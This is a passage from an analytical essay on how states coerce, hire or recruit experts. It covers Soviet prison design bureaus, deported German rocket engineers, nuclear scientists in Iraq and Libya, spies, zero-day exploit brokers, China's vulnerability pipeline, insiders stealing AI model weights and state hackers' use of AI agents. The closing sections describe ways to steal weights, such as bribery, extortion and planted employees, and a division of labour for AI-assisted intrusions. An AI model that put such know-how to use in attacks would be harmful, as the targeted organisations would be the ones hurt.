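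A reward would have to be as large as the punishment it replaced, and the master would have to give it whenever he judged that the worker had tried. If he misjudged effort 5% of the time, he would reward a diligent worker 19 times as often as he would otherwise punish him, so he would give up far less by using threats. At a 40% error rate, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and rewards would probably be better if the worker were a rare expert whom punishment might cripple.

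In *Slavery and Information* (2013), Dari-Mattiacci found that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves in jobs that were hard to monitor were more likely to gain their freedom. This also fits Fenoaltea's explanation, since careful work tends to be hard to monitor. If the problem is lack of information, a state that can test what its captives produce may get good work out of them, but better monitoring will not help if fear itself spoils the work.

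### When force increases effort

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, modelled an employer who can use force on a worker with no money. It goes as follows:

1. The employer decides how much to spend on force, or "guns". The term covers armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes it costly to refuse the job.
2. The employer offers a wage w if the project succeeds and a punishment p if it fails.
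3. The worker accepts or refuses. Refusing leaves the worker with an outside option worth u, minus the harm g that the employer can do before the worker gets away.
4. A worker who accepts chooses a level of effort a, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort has a personal cost, c(a).

The worker accepts only if the job is at least as good as refusing it:

a × w − (1 − a) × p − c(a) ≥ u − g

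A worker accepts a job only if it leaves him at least as well off as refusing, which economists call the participation constraint. Force makes refusing worse, so the employer can offer worse terms and the worker will still accept. In the model, each extra unit of force lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage only when the project succeeds, so force saves him more with a worker who often succeeds. A unit of force saves 0.8 on average if the worker succeeds eight times in ten, but only 0.3 if he succeeds three times in ten. Because effort makes success more likely, an employer who wants a lot of effort uses more force, and one who can use force more easily asks for more effort. Economists therefore call coercion and effort complements.

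In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers try harder than free ones, which counts against the claim that coerced work is always poor. The coerced workers are still worse off, and they lose more than the employer gains. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this extra effort might explain the high productivity that the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reported among slaves in the American South. Force only gets the worker to take the job. The effort comes from the difference between what happens to the worker if the project succeeds and if it fails, much as it does for a salesman on commission.

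The model also implies that people with worse alternatives face more coercion and work harder, but experts usually have good alternatives. Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, similarly argues that able people run away from rebel groups that coerce them because they know they can do well elsewhere. A government has more control over these alternatives than a rebel group does, because it can close its borders or imprison the expert.

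The model assumes that the employer cannot see effort but can see without error whether the project has succeeded, and that he keeps his promise about what will follow. For expert work, the assumption that he can judge success is the most questionable. Perón could not tell whether Richter's reactor worked, and a missile programme may run for years before anybody knows whether the missile flies. A frightened expert whose employer cannot judge the result may find it easier to fake success than to achieve it.

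An extension of the model comes closer to Fenoaltea's view. In it, workers can invest in skills before the employer decides how much force to use. Becoming more productive in that job would bring more force, so workers have a reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to their captor. They do better to learn skills they could use elsewhere, and may even gain by sabotaging the employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as another reason why coercion is less common in skilled work. The disincentive to learn matters less when a state captures someone who has already spent twenty years learning to design aircraft, because the state gets skills that somebody else paid for.

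### Stalin's prison design bureaus

In 1937 the Soviet police arrested Andrei Tupolev, one of the country's leading aircraft designers, on a false charge of selling military secrets to the Nazis. They did not arrest him to make him design a bomber. But according to Russian Life's *Andrey Tupolev*, Stalin soon realised that he needed the designers he had imprisoned, and in late 1938 authorised a special prison camp where they could work. VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) describes the site at Bolshevo, outside Moscow, as three buildings: a barracks, a kitchen and a room with desks. Russians called such a prison bureau a sharashka.

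HistoryNet describes the designers working under constant threat of reprisal, though nobody starved or physically tortured them there. Weapons and Warfare adds that they had obtained promises of early release in exchange for a new bomber. They also knew what the alternative was. For Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer who later led the Soviet space programme, this outside option, in the terms of the model, was about as bad as it could be. Before he arrived at Tupolev's bureau in September 1940, interrogators had broken his jaw, and scurvy in a Siberian camp had cost him all his teeth.

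Guards kept the prisoners in, and Stalin sent specifications through Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. But Tupolev, a prisoner himself, ran the technical work and led about 150 specialists. The police had arrested many of his colleagues too, so the camp held much of an existing team, along with its shared knowledge.

The results were good. A team under Vladimir Petlyakov designed the Pe-2, and Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2, a medium bomber whose prototype first flew in January 1941. According to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*, the authorities released Tupolev that July, and the first combat unit to fly the Tu-2 reported very favourably on it. MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-2* puts production at around 2,257 and says the aircraft's quality helped win Tupolev his release and later a Stalin Prize. Korolev was not freed until 1944.

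The Tu-2 is strong evidence that captives can do careful work, but much weaker evidence that captivity improved their work. Tupolev's aircraft had been setting world records before his arrest, and Korolev had been leading work on cruise missiles and a rocket-powered glider until his own arrest. In January 1938 the police shot the director and the chief engineer of Korolev's institute. The prison bureaus recovered part of what Stalin's police had destroyed. Korolev's greatest successes, the first intercontinental missile and Sputnik, came more than a decade after his release.

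Coercion was also unusually cheap for Stalin because he had little to lose from exposure. In the earlier comparison, the risk of exposure made up nearly half the cost of each attempt by a coerced expert. Without it, the invented cost per attempt is 1.1 for the coerced expert and 1.2 for the hired one. If 80% of the hired expert's work is sound, coercion is cheaper per sound result once about 73% of the coerced expert's work is sound. These figures leave out the cost of the experts who died.

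Prison science did worse where results were easier to manipulate. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016) describes camp laboratories where scientists had to produce work that suited their administrators, which distorted the science. An administrator can accept a pleasing medical result without testing it rigorously, but a bomber's flaws are harder to ignore because it has to fly. Tupolev's engineers also had plenty to fear, so the contrast gives some support to Dari-Mattiacci's view that information matters more than fear.

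### The German rocket engineers

The Soviet Union's treatment of German rocket engineers allows a rough comparison between voluntary and coerced work, because some of them worked for the Soviets first as recruits and then as deportees. Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control system, turned down an American offer and joined the Soviets in occupied Germany. They gave him a good salary and a large house, and he could stay in his own country. By 1946 the restored production line was turning out V-2s fit to fly, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*.

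Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers arrived at the homes of leading German technical staff, told them to pack, offered to help, and promised them a five-year contract. Gröttrup, one of the specialists, dictated a letter of protest on the train. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*, the authorities planned to deport 2,200 specialists, more than half of them in aviation, or between 6,000 and 7,000 people including families.

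The Soviet Union used both force and comfort to get work from the German rocket specialists. Near Moscow, Gröttrup had a six-room villa and a BMW with a driver. But many of the Germans went straight to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake some 200 miles from the capital, and he later joined them. They lived behind barbed wire and could leave only for limited periods with a Soviet escort. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the armaments ministry had ordered the island branch set up in August 1946, before it deported the Germans, to employ them while keeping them away from the main rocket work.

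Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of armaments, reported to Beria on what they had achieved. Ustinov (1951), in *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria*, went through the record year by year:

| Year | Work by the German specialists |
|---|---|
| 1947 | Helped restore the V-2's technical documents, assemble ten rockets from German parts and test them in flight |
| 1948 | Designed a rocket with a range of 800 km and outlined one with a range of 2,500 km |
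| 1949 | Designed a rocket to carry three tons 3,000 km; the Soviets dropped it as too bulky, with too many unsolved problems |
| 1950 | Built an improved simulator, measuring equipment and parts of a guidance system |
| 1951 | Built more simulators and test equipment |

By October 1951 there were 166 specialists still at work. Ustinov wrote that they had helped considerably at first, especially in reconstructing German designs, but were no longer giving substantial aid. He blamed their long separation from modern science and technology, without mentioning that his own ministry had imposed it.

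The Germans themselves made much the same complaint. In December 1948 Gröttrup told a visiting delegation that developing his new rocket further made no sense unless his team could do experiments. The review ended well, but nobody built the rocket. Korolev, by then a free man with a rival design, had opposed German involvement from the start. Some of the Germans ended up designing boat engines, and the team suffered from depression, heavy drinking and suicide attempts. The first group went home in 1951, and most of the others, including Gröttrup, followed by the end of 1953.

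Historians still disagree about how much the Germans contributed. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer who worked with them, saw no trace of their work in the missile that launched Sputnik. But the Dresden historian Olaf Przybilski points to the missile's conical shape, which resembles one that Gröttrup's team had proposed. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the Germans' ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work, which seems fair.

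The Soviets fairly quickly got the Germans' help in rebuilding a weapon the Germans already understood, but never gave them a proper chance to invent anything new. The decline after 1947 therefore does not prove that coerced people cannot invent. The distrust that comes with coercion made it harder for the Soviets to get more from the Germans, because a state is unlikely to show its newest work to foreigners it has deported, and experts who cannot see that work fall behind.

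### Iraq and Libya

Saddam Hussein's regime detained two of its leading nuclear scientists within weeks of each other, and they responded very differently. In December 1979, the security services arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist who advised Iraq's atomic energy commission, and tortured him. When Saddam's half-brother later asked him to help with a nuclear weapon, he refused. He spent about ten years in solitary confinement and escaped during the Gulf War in 1991, having done no weapons work for the regime.

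Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist, protested at al-Shahristani's arrest, and the regime detained him too. It released him in September 1981, after about twenty months, and he then led Iraq's secret effort to enrich uranium. It is hard to say how much fear motivated him. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, which may have given him a patriotic motive, and the job brought rank, money and a large staff. Very few people in Iraq could have checked his technical decisions. His teams relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. By 1991 they had produced only a small amount of enriched uranium, none of it suitable for a bomb. War and inspections then ended the programme, and Jafar left Iraq in 2003.

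The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks this kind of disappointment is typical. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that nuclear programmes depend on scientists' professional pride and on managers who respect it. Leaders who rule through personal power tend to interfere in technical decisions, set impossible deadlines and frighten people, which slows the work. His essay *Botching the Bomb*, published the same year, calculated that successful nuclear programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen. Export controls also became much stricter over that period, so bad management cannot be the whole explanation, though Hymans thinks it is the larger part.

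Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), puts more weight on how little the leaders of Iraq and Libya knew about their own programmes. Both leaders had weakened state institutions to protect themselves, and then lacked officials who could plan a large technical project and check its progress. In Iraq, this let scientists and managers work without clear direction or hide delays. Libya had a more basic shortage of trained people, so frightening its few scientists would have done little good. Muammar Gaddafi's government bought centrifuge parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had assembled few of them when it gave up the programme in 2003.

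The Soviet atomic bomb is hard to reconcile with the view that fear ruins nuclear programmes. Beria ran the project, everyone in it knew what he could do to them, and they tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies in the American project helped a great deal, and Stalin interfered less than his reputation might suggest. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) relates that when an ideological campaign threatened the country's physicists, Stalin told Beria to leave them in peace, because they could always shoot them later. If the story is true, the Soviet case fits Hymans's argument better than its success alone would suggest, because the physicists were in danger but mostly made the technical decisions themselves.

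Hymans argues that such leaders meddle too much, while Braut-Hegghammer argues that they know too little. Saddam may well have done both. I find Braut-Hegghammer's account more useful for thinking about coercion because it explains why threats worked for Stalin while similar ones did little for Saddam. Stalin had capable people to run his projects and could find out whether they were succeeding.

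### A hacker in the security service

Dmitry Dokuchaev's case is the only cyber case here with much public detail. According to Russian press reports in 2017, he was a hacker when the Federal Security Service (FSB) forced him to work for it by threatening to prosecute him for bank card fraud. The claim rests on unnamed sources, but it fits other accounts of Russian pressure on hackers. By 2016 he was an officer in the FSB's cyber unit.

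In March 2017 American prosecutors charged him with helping to direct and pay the criminal hackers who had broken into Yahoo and stolen data on at least 500 million accounts. If this charge and the story of his recruitment are both true, the FSB gained a very productive officer through a threat of prosecution. But the Russian authorities had already arrested him on a charge of treason in December 2016, and a court sentenced him to six years in 2019.

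The case shows how control over a coerced expert can weaken. To make full use of a skilled hacker, the FSB gave him rank, secrets and contacts, and each of these made him harder to control than he had been when he was facing a fraud charge. The case is weaker evidence that being recruited by threat led him to turn on the FSB, because Sergei Mikhailov, a more senior officer in the same unit, was sentenced to 22 years in prison in the same affair, and nobody has suggested that the FSB forced him to join.

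### When coerced experts deliver

Coerced experts seem to do best when they have a competent supervisor, a product that is easy to test, a closed site and some hope of release or reward. Tupolev's bureau had all four. These conditions are only a rough guide to what to look for, because they come from a few famous cases and failed prison projects are less likely to have left a record.

Competent supervision is probably the hardest condition for a weak state to meet. A government with people who can judge a missile design may already have people who can produce one. A government without them can appoint the most capable captive to run the others, as Stalin did, but then it depends on that person's honesty. A good test partly makes up for poor supervision. A rocket flight or a successful intrusion can show an official without technical knowledge whether the job is done, although it may not reveal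 a fault that appears only later. Biological weapons are harder to test safely and secretly, so a government might wrongly believe for years that it had a working one.

Closing the site stops people leaving, but it also cuts them off from colleagues and new ideas. This isolation did little harm to Tupolev's team, which the police had largely kept together and which finished its bomber within a few years, but it harmed the German experts much more. Hackers would probably suffer even sooner, because software changes every week and they usually need an internet connection to do their work. That connection would also give them a way to ask for help.

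The hope of release works best on a state's own citizens. After his release, Tupolev went on designing aircraft for the Soviet Union, where his career and his colleagues were. The German experts it had held went home, and British and American intelligence officers questioned many of them about what they had seen. A state that wants to keep its programme secret therefore has a reason not to release foreign experts, and experts who suspect this have less reason to do good work.

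## What it takes to hire, bribe or recruit experts

Experts who want the money or believe in the cause do not need guards and usually have some reason to do the work properly. A government that can find enough of them has little reason to threaten anyone. How hard they are to find depends a good deal on whether the government wants weapons engineers, secrets or software flaws.

### Weapons scientists for hire

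Libya bought centrifuge parts from a network of willing sellers but mostly failed to assemble them. Abdul Qadeer Khan was working for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s when he saw secret designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered to help build a bomb. He later sold much the same technology to Iran, starting in the late 1980s, and then to North Korea and Libya. His partners were mostly businessmen and engineers: a Sri Lankan trader in Dubai handled orders, a Malaysian factory machined parts, and the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his two sons also took part. Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and also received drawings of a nuclear warhead. Estimates of what it paid run to around $100 million.

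Libya bought centrifuge equipment, but its money did not get it enough people who could make the equipment work. Iran started from the same Pakistani design and eventually ran thousands of centrifuges, but this took about twenty years and many more engineers than Libya had.

People who sell to one government may also sell to another. Urs Tinner, one of the sons, has said he was informing the CIA while working at the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 American officials and their allies stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya, and two months later Gaddafi's government gave up its programme. A state that hires through a network like Khan's spends less on guards, but its chance of exposure is surely higher than the 5% assumed in the earlier hypothetical comparison.

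Iraq bought less outside help but got better results. In the late 1980s, while Jafar's teams worked on electromagnetic separation, a separate Iraqi group hired several German centrifuge specialists. One of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, brought secret documents and carbon-fibre rotors, and by 1990 the Iraqis were running a test centrifuge. The Gulf War ended the work before they could build centrifuges in quantity. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

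A civilian contract can make hiring easier still, because the expert may never have to decide whether to work on a weapon. Vyacheslav Danilenko spent decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, where he worked on making tiny diamonds with explosives. After the Soviet collapse he went into business in Ukraine. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reports that business was poor and that he approached the Iranian embassy in 1995. He worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially on diamonds.

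In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for detonating high explosives, which it considered relevant to a nuclear weapon. The agency did not name him, but journalists soon identified him as Danilenko. He told Russian reporters that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear programme. Both statements could be true without contradicting the agency's report, because someone who lectures on explosions for six years can teach a weapons team a lot, even if nobody tells him who is in the audience.

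Danilenko was one of many Soviet specialists whose income collapsed in the 1990s. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber asked 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About 20% said they would consider it.

Far fewer Russian scientists took jobs in places like Tehran than the fifth who said they might. But a few dozen with the right experience would be plenty for a covert programme. North Korea nearly got that many in late 1992, when the Russian authorities stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for Pyongyang with their families.

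Western governments tried to outbid such employers. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 with American, European and Japanese money, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Ball and Gerber found that scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to consider working in the four countries. The grants may not explain the whole difference, since scientists who can win them probably have better prospects and may already have been friendlier to the West.

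Soon after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros funded grants of about $500 each for more than 28,000 scientists. Eligibility depended on past publications, so the economist Ina Ganguli could compare scientists just above the cut-off with those just below it. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), she found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science. We can't tell from this result whether any of them would otherwise have gone to Iran.

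Not all the money reached the people who worried Western governments. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined 97 projects in a similar Department of Energy scheme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on them had not claimed any weapons experience. The grants probably helped on balance, by raising the offer a foreign weapons programme had to beat, but they could do little about someone like Schaab, who already lived in a rich country.

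The supply of Soviet weapons scientists is also running out. An engineer who was 35 when the Soviet Union dissolved is now 70. A government looking for foreign experts today has fewer unemployed bomb designers to choose from than Iran had in 1995, which is one reason it might consider AI more seriously.

### Spies who volunteer

Two of the most valuable spies in the American atomic bomb project volunteered. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, told a fellow communist in England that he had information the Soviets might want. Ted Hall was 19 and working on the bomb when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Both gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting it from two people made Soviet officials more confident that it was not an American trick, which partly solved the monitoring problem.

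Most Americans caught spying since then also volunteered. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* describes a Defense Security Service database of 148 Americans caught between 1945 and 1998. Of the 140 whose route into spying was recorded, 87 volunteered, usually by contacting foreign officials. Family or friends recruited another 24, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 29, few of them by coercion.

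Pay was usually low. The database had payment estimates for 115 cases:

| Money received | Number of spies | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 44% |
| $50 to $1,000 | 14 | 12% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 16 | 14% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 22 | 19% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 8 | 7% |
| $1 million or more | 4 | 3% |

The median spy in this table received between $50 and $1,000. Money was still the most common motive, and it was at least part of the motive for 73% of the volunteers, so many of them evidently expected more than they got.

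Later cases look similar. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 offenders, including 67 who began in 1990 or later. Of those 67, 60% volunteered and 68% received no payment. Some of the fall in the share who were paid comes from a change in who is counted. The study also includes people who broke export laws or leaked secrets, and nobody would expect a foreign intelligence service to pay someone for leaking to the press. About a fifth of the recent group had not committed classic espionage, meaning they had not passed government secrets to a foreign state.

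Both studies cover only people who got caught, which probably makes volunteers look more common than they are. In Fischer's figures, the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers in the act, but only 7% of recruited spies. A foreign service that picks a target can prepare, whereas a volunteer who telephones an embassy may soon be talking to the FBI. If recruits are also better at avoiding arrest later, there are more of them than the database shows.

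### Why a particular expert costs more

These figures are weak evidence that a state could buy a missile engineer for $1,000. The authorities stopped many of the unpaid spies at the first attempt, before they could collect, and others did not want money. Neither group reveals much about what a comfortable engineer with no grievance would charge. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames asked for $50,000 when he volunteered to the Soviets in 1985, and he received about $2.5 million over the next nine years. Moscow thought he was worth the money, and he exposed many of the CIA's best sources.

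A state that waits for volunteers also has to take whoever turns up. As an invented example, if one cleared employee in 1,000 were willing to spy, there would be about five willing people among 5,000 with access to some useful secret. But if only 50 people had the skill a programme needs, there would be about a 5% chance that even one of them was willing.

The state also does not know which expert would agree, and anyone who would not may report the approach. If each unwilling person has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance of approaching ten of them without a report is under 3%. A careful intelligence service would study candidates for months before approaching any of them, and would drop most of them. This work costs far more than the bribe, and a table of payments to spies does not include it.

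Foreign services can use people's connections abroad to narrow their search for recruits. Of the Americans they recruited, 70% had relatives abroad, compared with 33% of the volunteers. Fischer adds that the relative usually played no part in the recruitment, so the difference may only mean that the services looked among people they found easier to get to know, who are not necessarily those with the best access.

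A recruit normally stays in their old job. If a state wants someone to spend three years getting its own rocket engine to work, it has to persuade them to move, which is a bigger request and much harder to hide.

### The market for software flaws

Brokers who buy zero-days avoid most of this searching, because they publish a price and wait for sellers to come to them. They pay for exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to break into a device, and sell them on, mainly to governments. The highest advertised prices have risen a great deal:

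| Year | Broker | Highest public offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $9 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million |

The two Crowdfense figures come from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reported the latest offer, which was for tools that would let a government break into any smartphone with a text message. Most exploits sell for much less. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* lists Crowdfense as offering $5–7 million for a way to break into an iPhone without the owner touching anything, and $2–3 million for one that breaks into the Chrome browser if the victim clicks a link. Flaws in edge devices, which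 connect an organisation's network to the internet, sell for far less.

The prices brokers advertise for exploits may differ from what they pay. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine called $20 million "irrationally high" for such an exploit, while the head of Operation Zero told TechCrunch that rival brokers were probably paying more than their public lists showed, according to SecurityWeek. Some advertisers may not have the money. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) found that a firm offering million-dollar payouts was run by two convicted felons whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

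Governments do buy many exploits, though. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) cites Google's finding that companies selling to governments were behind about half of the zero-days it caught attackers using in 2023 and 2024. She also describes three problems with the market: middlemen push up prices, sellers swing between too much work and none, and buyers can almost never be sure that nobody else has the same exploit. Two governments may be paying for the same flaw, and if either is careless and the software's maker finds out, both lose it.

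AI may change these prices. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that a widely available model found one critical flaw for about $4 in September 2026, although finding a flaw is only part of building a working exploit. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls the future of the market one of the most hotly debated topics in the field.

### Peter Williams

A buyer may need to do little to recruit an expert, as the case of Peter Williams shows. Williams, an Australian, was an executive at Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the American government and its closest allies. In April 2022 he opened an email account as "John Taylor" and offered an exploit to a Russian broker, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). American officials later named the broker as Operation Zero. Williams kept selling until the summer of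 2025, even after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts.

Williams stole eight components. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) puts his employer's loss at $35 million. His contracts were worth up to $4 million, but the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia says he received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. He was sentenced to just over seven years in prison and, according to Zero Day, must pay $11.3 million in restitution.

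The contracts addressed the problem of checking an expert's work. The broker paid the first instalment only after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. Williams therefore stood to lose money if the code failed, whereas a captive would have had good reason to hand over something that failed a week later. Court documents quoted by Zero Day show a first contract for about $240,000 and one in December 2023 for $2 million, in line with a price the broker had advertised that September. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

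Kidnapping him would have been pointless because the code was on a network with no internet connection, and he got it out by going to the office with a portable drive. His seniority also helped. When Trenchant discovered a leak in October 2024, it put him in charge of the investigation and fired one of his subordinates.

He was also not an obvious target for a recruiter. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant while he was stealing from it. His lawyer blamed the thefts on depression and job stress, while prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury. A foreign service going through a list of Trenchant's staff could easily have passed over its well-paid future general manager, but he still responded to a public price list.

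It is less clear how much of this reached the Russian state. Operation Zero advertises the Russian government as a customer, but Williams's lawyer said that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the government would get the tools. When the US Treasury sanctioned the broker in February 2026, it said that the stolen tools had gone to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Sanctions do real harm to a broker but add little to the pressure on a government already under so many.

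### China's pipeline

China gets security flaws from its own researchers through a mix of rewards and legal duties. Regulations that took effect in 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The regulations only encourage independent researchers to report, but they bar researchers from giving unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the reporting duty too broadly, as covering every flaw that anyone discovers.

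A vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, rewards contributors with money, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts. Hacking contests also pay well, and the 2024 Matrix Cup had a prize fund of $2.75 million. Contests can also supply exploits directly to the state. In 2018 a researcher won $200,000 at the Tianfu Cup for an exploit that took over an iPhone. According to a 2021 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Chinese intelligence used it to spy on Uyghurs in the two months before Apple fixed the flaw.

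The state also hires contractors and pays some of them by result. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an American indictment of staff at one contractor, i-Soon, put the price of a hacked email account at $10,000 to $75,000. An official who knows nothing about hacking can check this work by opening the inbox.

The law involves some compulsion, since a company that keeps quiet about a flaw risks a penalty. But the state doesn't have to lock anyone up, because the law only requires companies to report what they already know. Looking for flaws takes care and skill, and the state encourages it with prizes and contracts rather than force. The ban on sharing with foreigners works like the "guns" in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because it leaves researchers with fewer other buyers and lets the state pay less than an open market would.

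Under this system, a researcher who expects the security ministry to take a discovery may not report it, or may quietly sell it to someone else. Outsiders also struggle to tell how well the system works. Recorded Future counts twelve zero-days that China reportedly used in 2023 and five in 2024. It suspects that the government is stockpiling zero-days, but accepts that the fall may partly reflect limits on what outsiders can see.

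Few countries could copy China's approach. DeSombre Bernsen judges that China's supply of home-grown hackers is much larger than America's, and a reporting law is of little use to a country with hardly any security researchers. North Korea has to train its own hackers, and a rich but small state will probably go to the brokers.

### Insiders at AI companies

A state could replace a good deal of this recruiting by obtaining an AI company's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that contain its abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model as privately as an open-weight one. A state short of experts might gain more from bribing one employee with access to a very capable model's weights than from hiring a team of hackers.

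*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of stealing weights. These include bribery, extortion, planting employees and putting pressure on the company itself, for example through an investor who later demands access. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they differed widely on how feasible it was to recruit or pressure them.

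RAND argues that bribing an insider is easier than most people assume, because recruiters can hide whom they work for. Someone who would never help a foreign government might help a person posing as a campaigner for openness, or a company that seems to be paying for a product trial. Hiding the employer also lowers the risk of being reported, since an employee who complains to the security team will describe the wrong culprit. The 30% in the earlier example could therefore be too high, or at least a report might do the state less harm.

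In RAND's account, paying people and threatening them can overlap. An adversary can draw an employee into a small breach of the rules and then threaten to reveal it, so that what began as a favour continues under duress. Even minor criminals can threaten someone at home. States can also jail people or target their families, but RAND warns that harsher tactics are riskier and harder to carry out. Its examples come from other settings, such as accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

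Planting an employee takes more time and resources, because the state has to train a strong candidate and wait for the company to hire them. In return, the state gets reliable access through someone who was loyal to it from the start. The same agent can apply to several companies, since they look for similar qualifications.

The best-documented recent theft involved a willing insider. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train AI, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Prosecutors said he had also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. He does not seem to have taken any model weights, and ambition is enough to explain what he did, without any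 threats.

Companies, like states, are tempted to acquire their rivals' expertise. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Companies can often gain expertise legally by hiring a rival's staff, as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did in early 2025 when it hired a senior Google researcher to lead its AI research. A good researcher brings years of judgement about which experiments are worth running, which the former employer's security checks cannot detect.

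Weights are easier to protect than ideas. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, whereas the weights of a leading model were already thought to fill terabytes of storage. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access. A recruiter is then less likely to find someone willing to help, but a determined state can focus its pressure on the few who still have access, and they may need more protection than their colleagues.

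## Cyber operations: what AI now does for state hackers

AI is more likely to make up for a government's shortage of hackers than for a shortage of missile engineers, because hacking needs no laboratory and its results are quick to test. If an exploit breaks into a test machine, the official who ordered it can see that it works without understanding how. Such tests remove much of the monitoring problem that let Richter fool Perón for years, but the official still cannot tell from a successful break-in whether the defenders have noticed or whether the files are worth stealing.

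Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identifies two past limits on cyber operations, the supply of working exploits and the supply of people skilled enough to use them. A government with money can buy exploits from brokers, but it still has to find the people. AI now eases both shortages, though it helps with some parts of the work much more than others.

### Who does which part of the work

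An operation involves roughly five kinds of work. By late 2026, the division of labour in the best-documented cases looked like this:

| Kind of work | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Most of it, including lists of exposed machines and of staff to deceive | Choose the targets |
| Finding flaws | Searches software day and night and finds some zero-days | Choose the software and check doubtful findings |
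| Writing tools | Writes and repairs much of the code | Decide what the tools should do and refine the AI's instructions |
| Running the intrusion | Many of the steps, especially in weakly defended networks | Approve risky steps and handle the hardest targets |
| Sorting what is taken | Reads, organises and ranks it | Decide what it means and what to keep |

State hackers use AI most for research and sorting, where mistakes do little harm. If it misreads a company's website or misfiles an email, the operation can continue. A mistake inside someone else's network can expose the whole operation, which is a good reason for people to keep approving the risky steps themselves.

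A Russian espionage group used AI at every stage of its operations before Anthropic cut off its access in 2026. Anthropic's attribution fits public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI built its target lists, set up its deceptive emails, ran parts of the intrusions and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected one of the group's tools, AI agents (programs that can take a series of actions on their own) rebuilt it. The human operators intervened mostly to refine the agents' instructions.

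This group also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days it worked out the product's design, its parts and suppliers, and details of a model the company had not yet announced. A government that can steal such a design has less need to bribe or seize the engineers who made it, although whoever builds the copy will still lack those engineers' practical skill.

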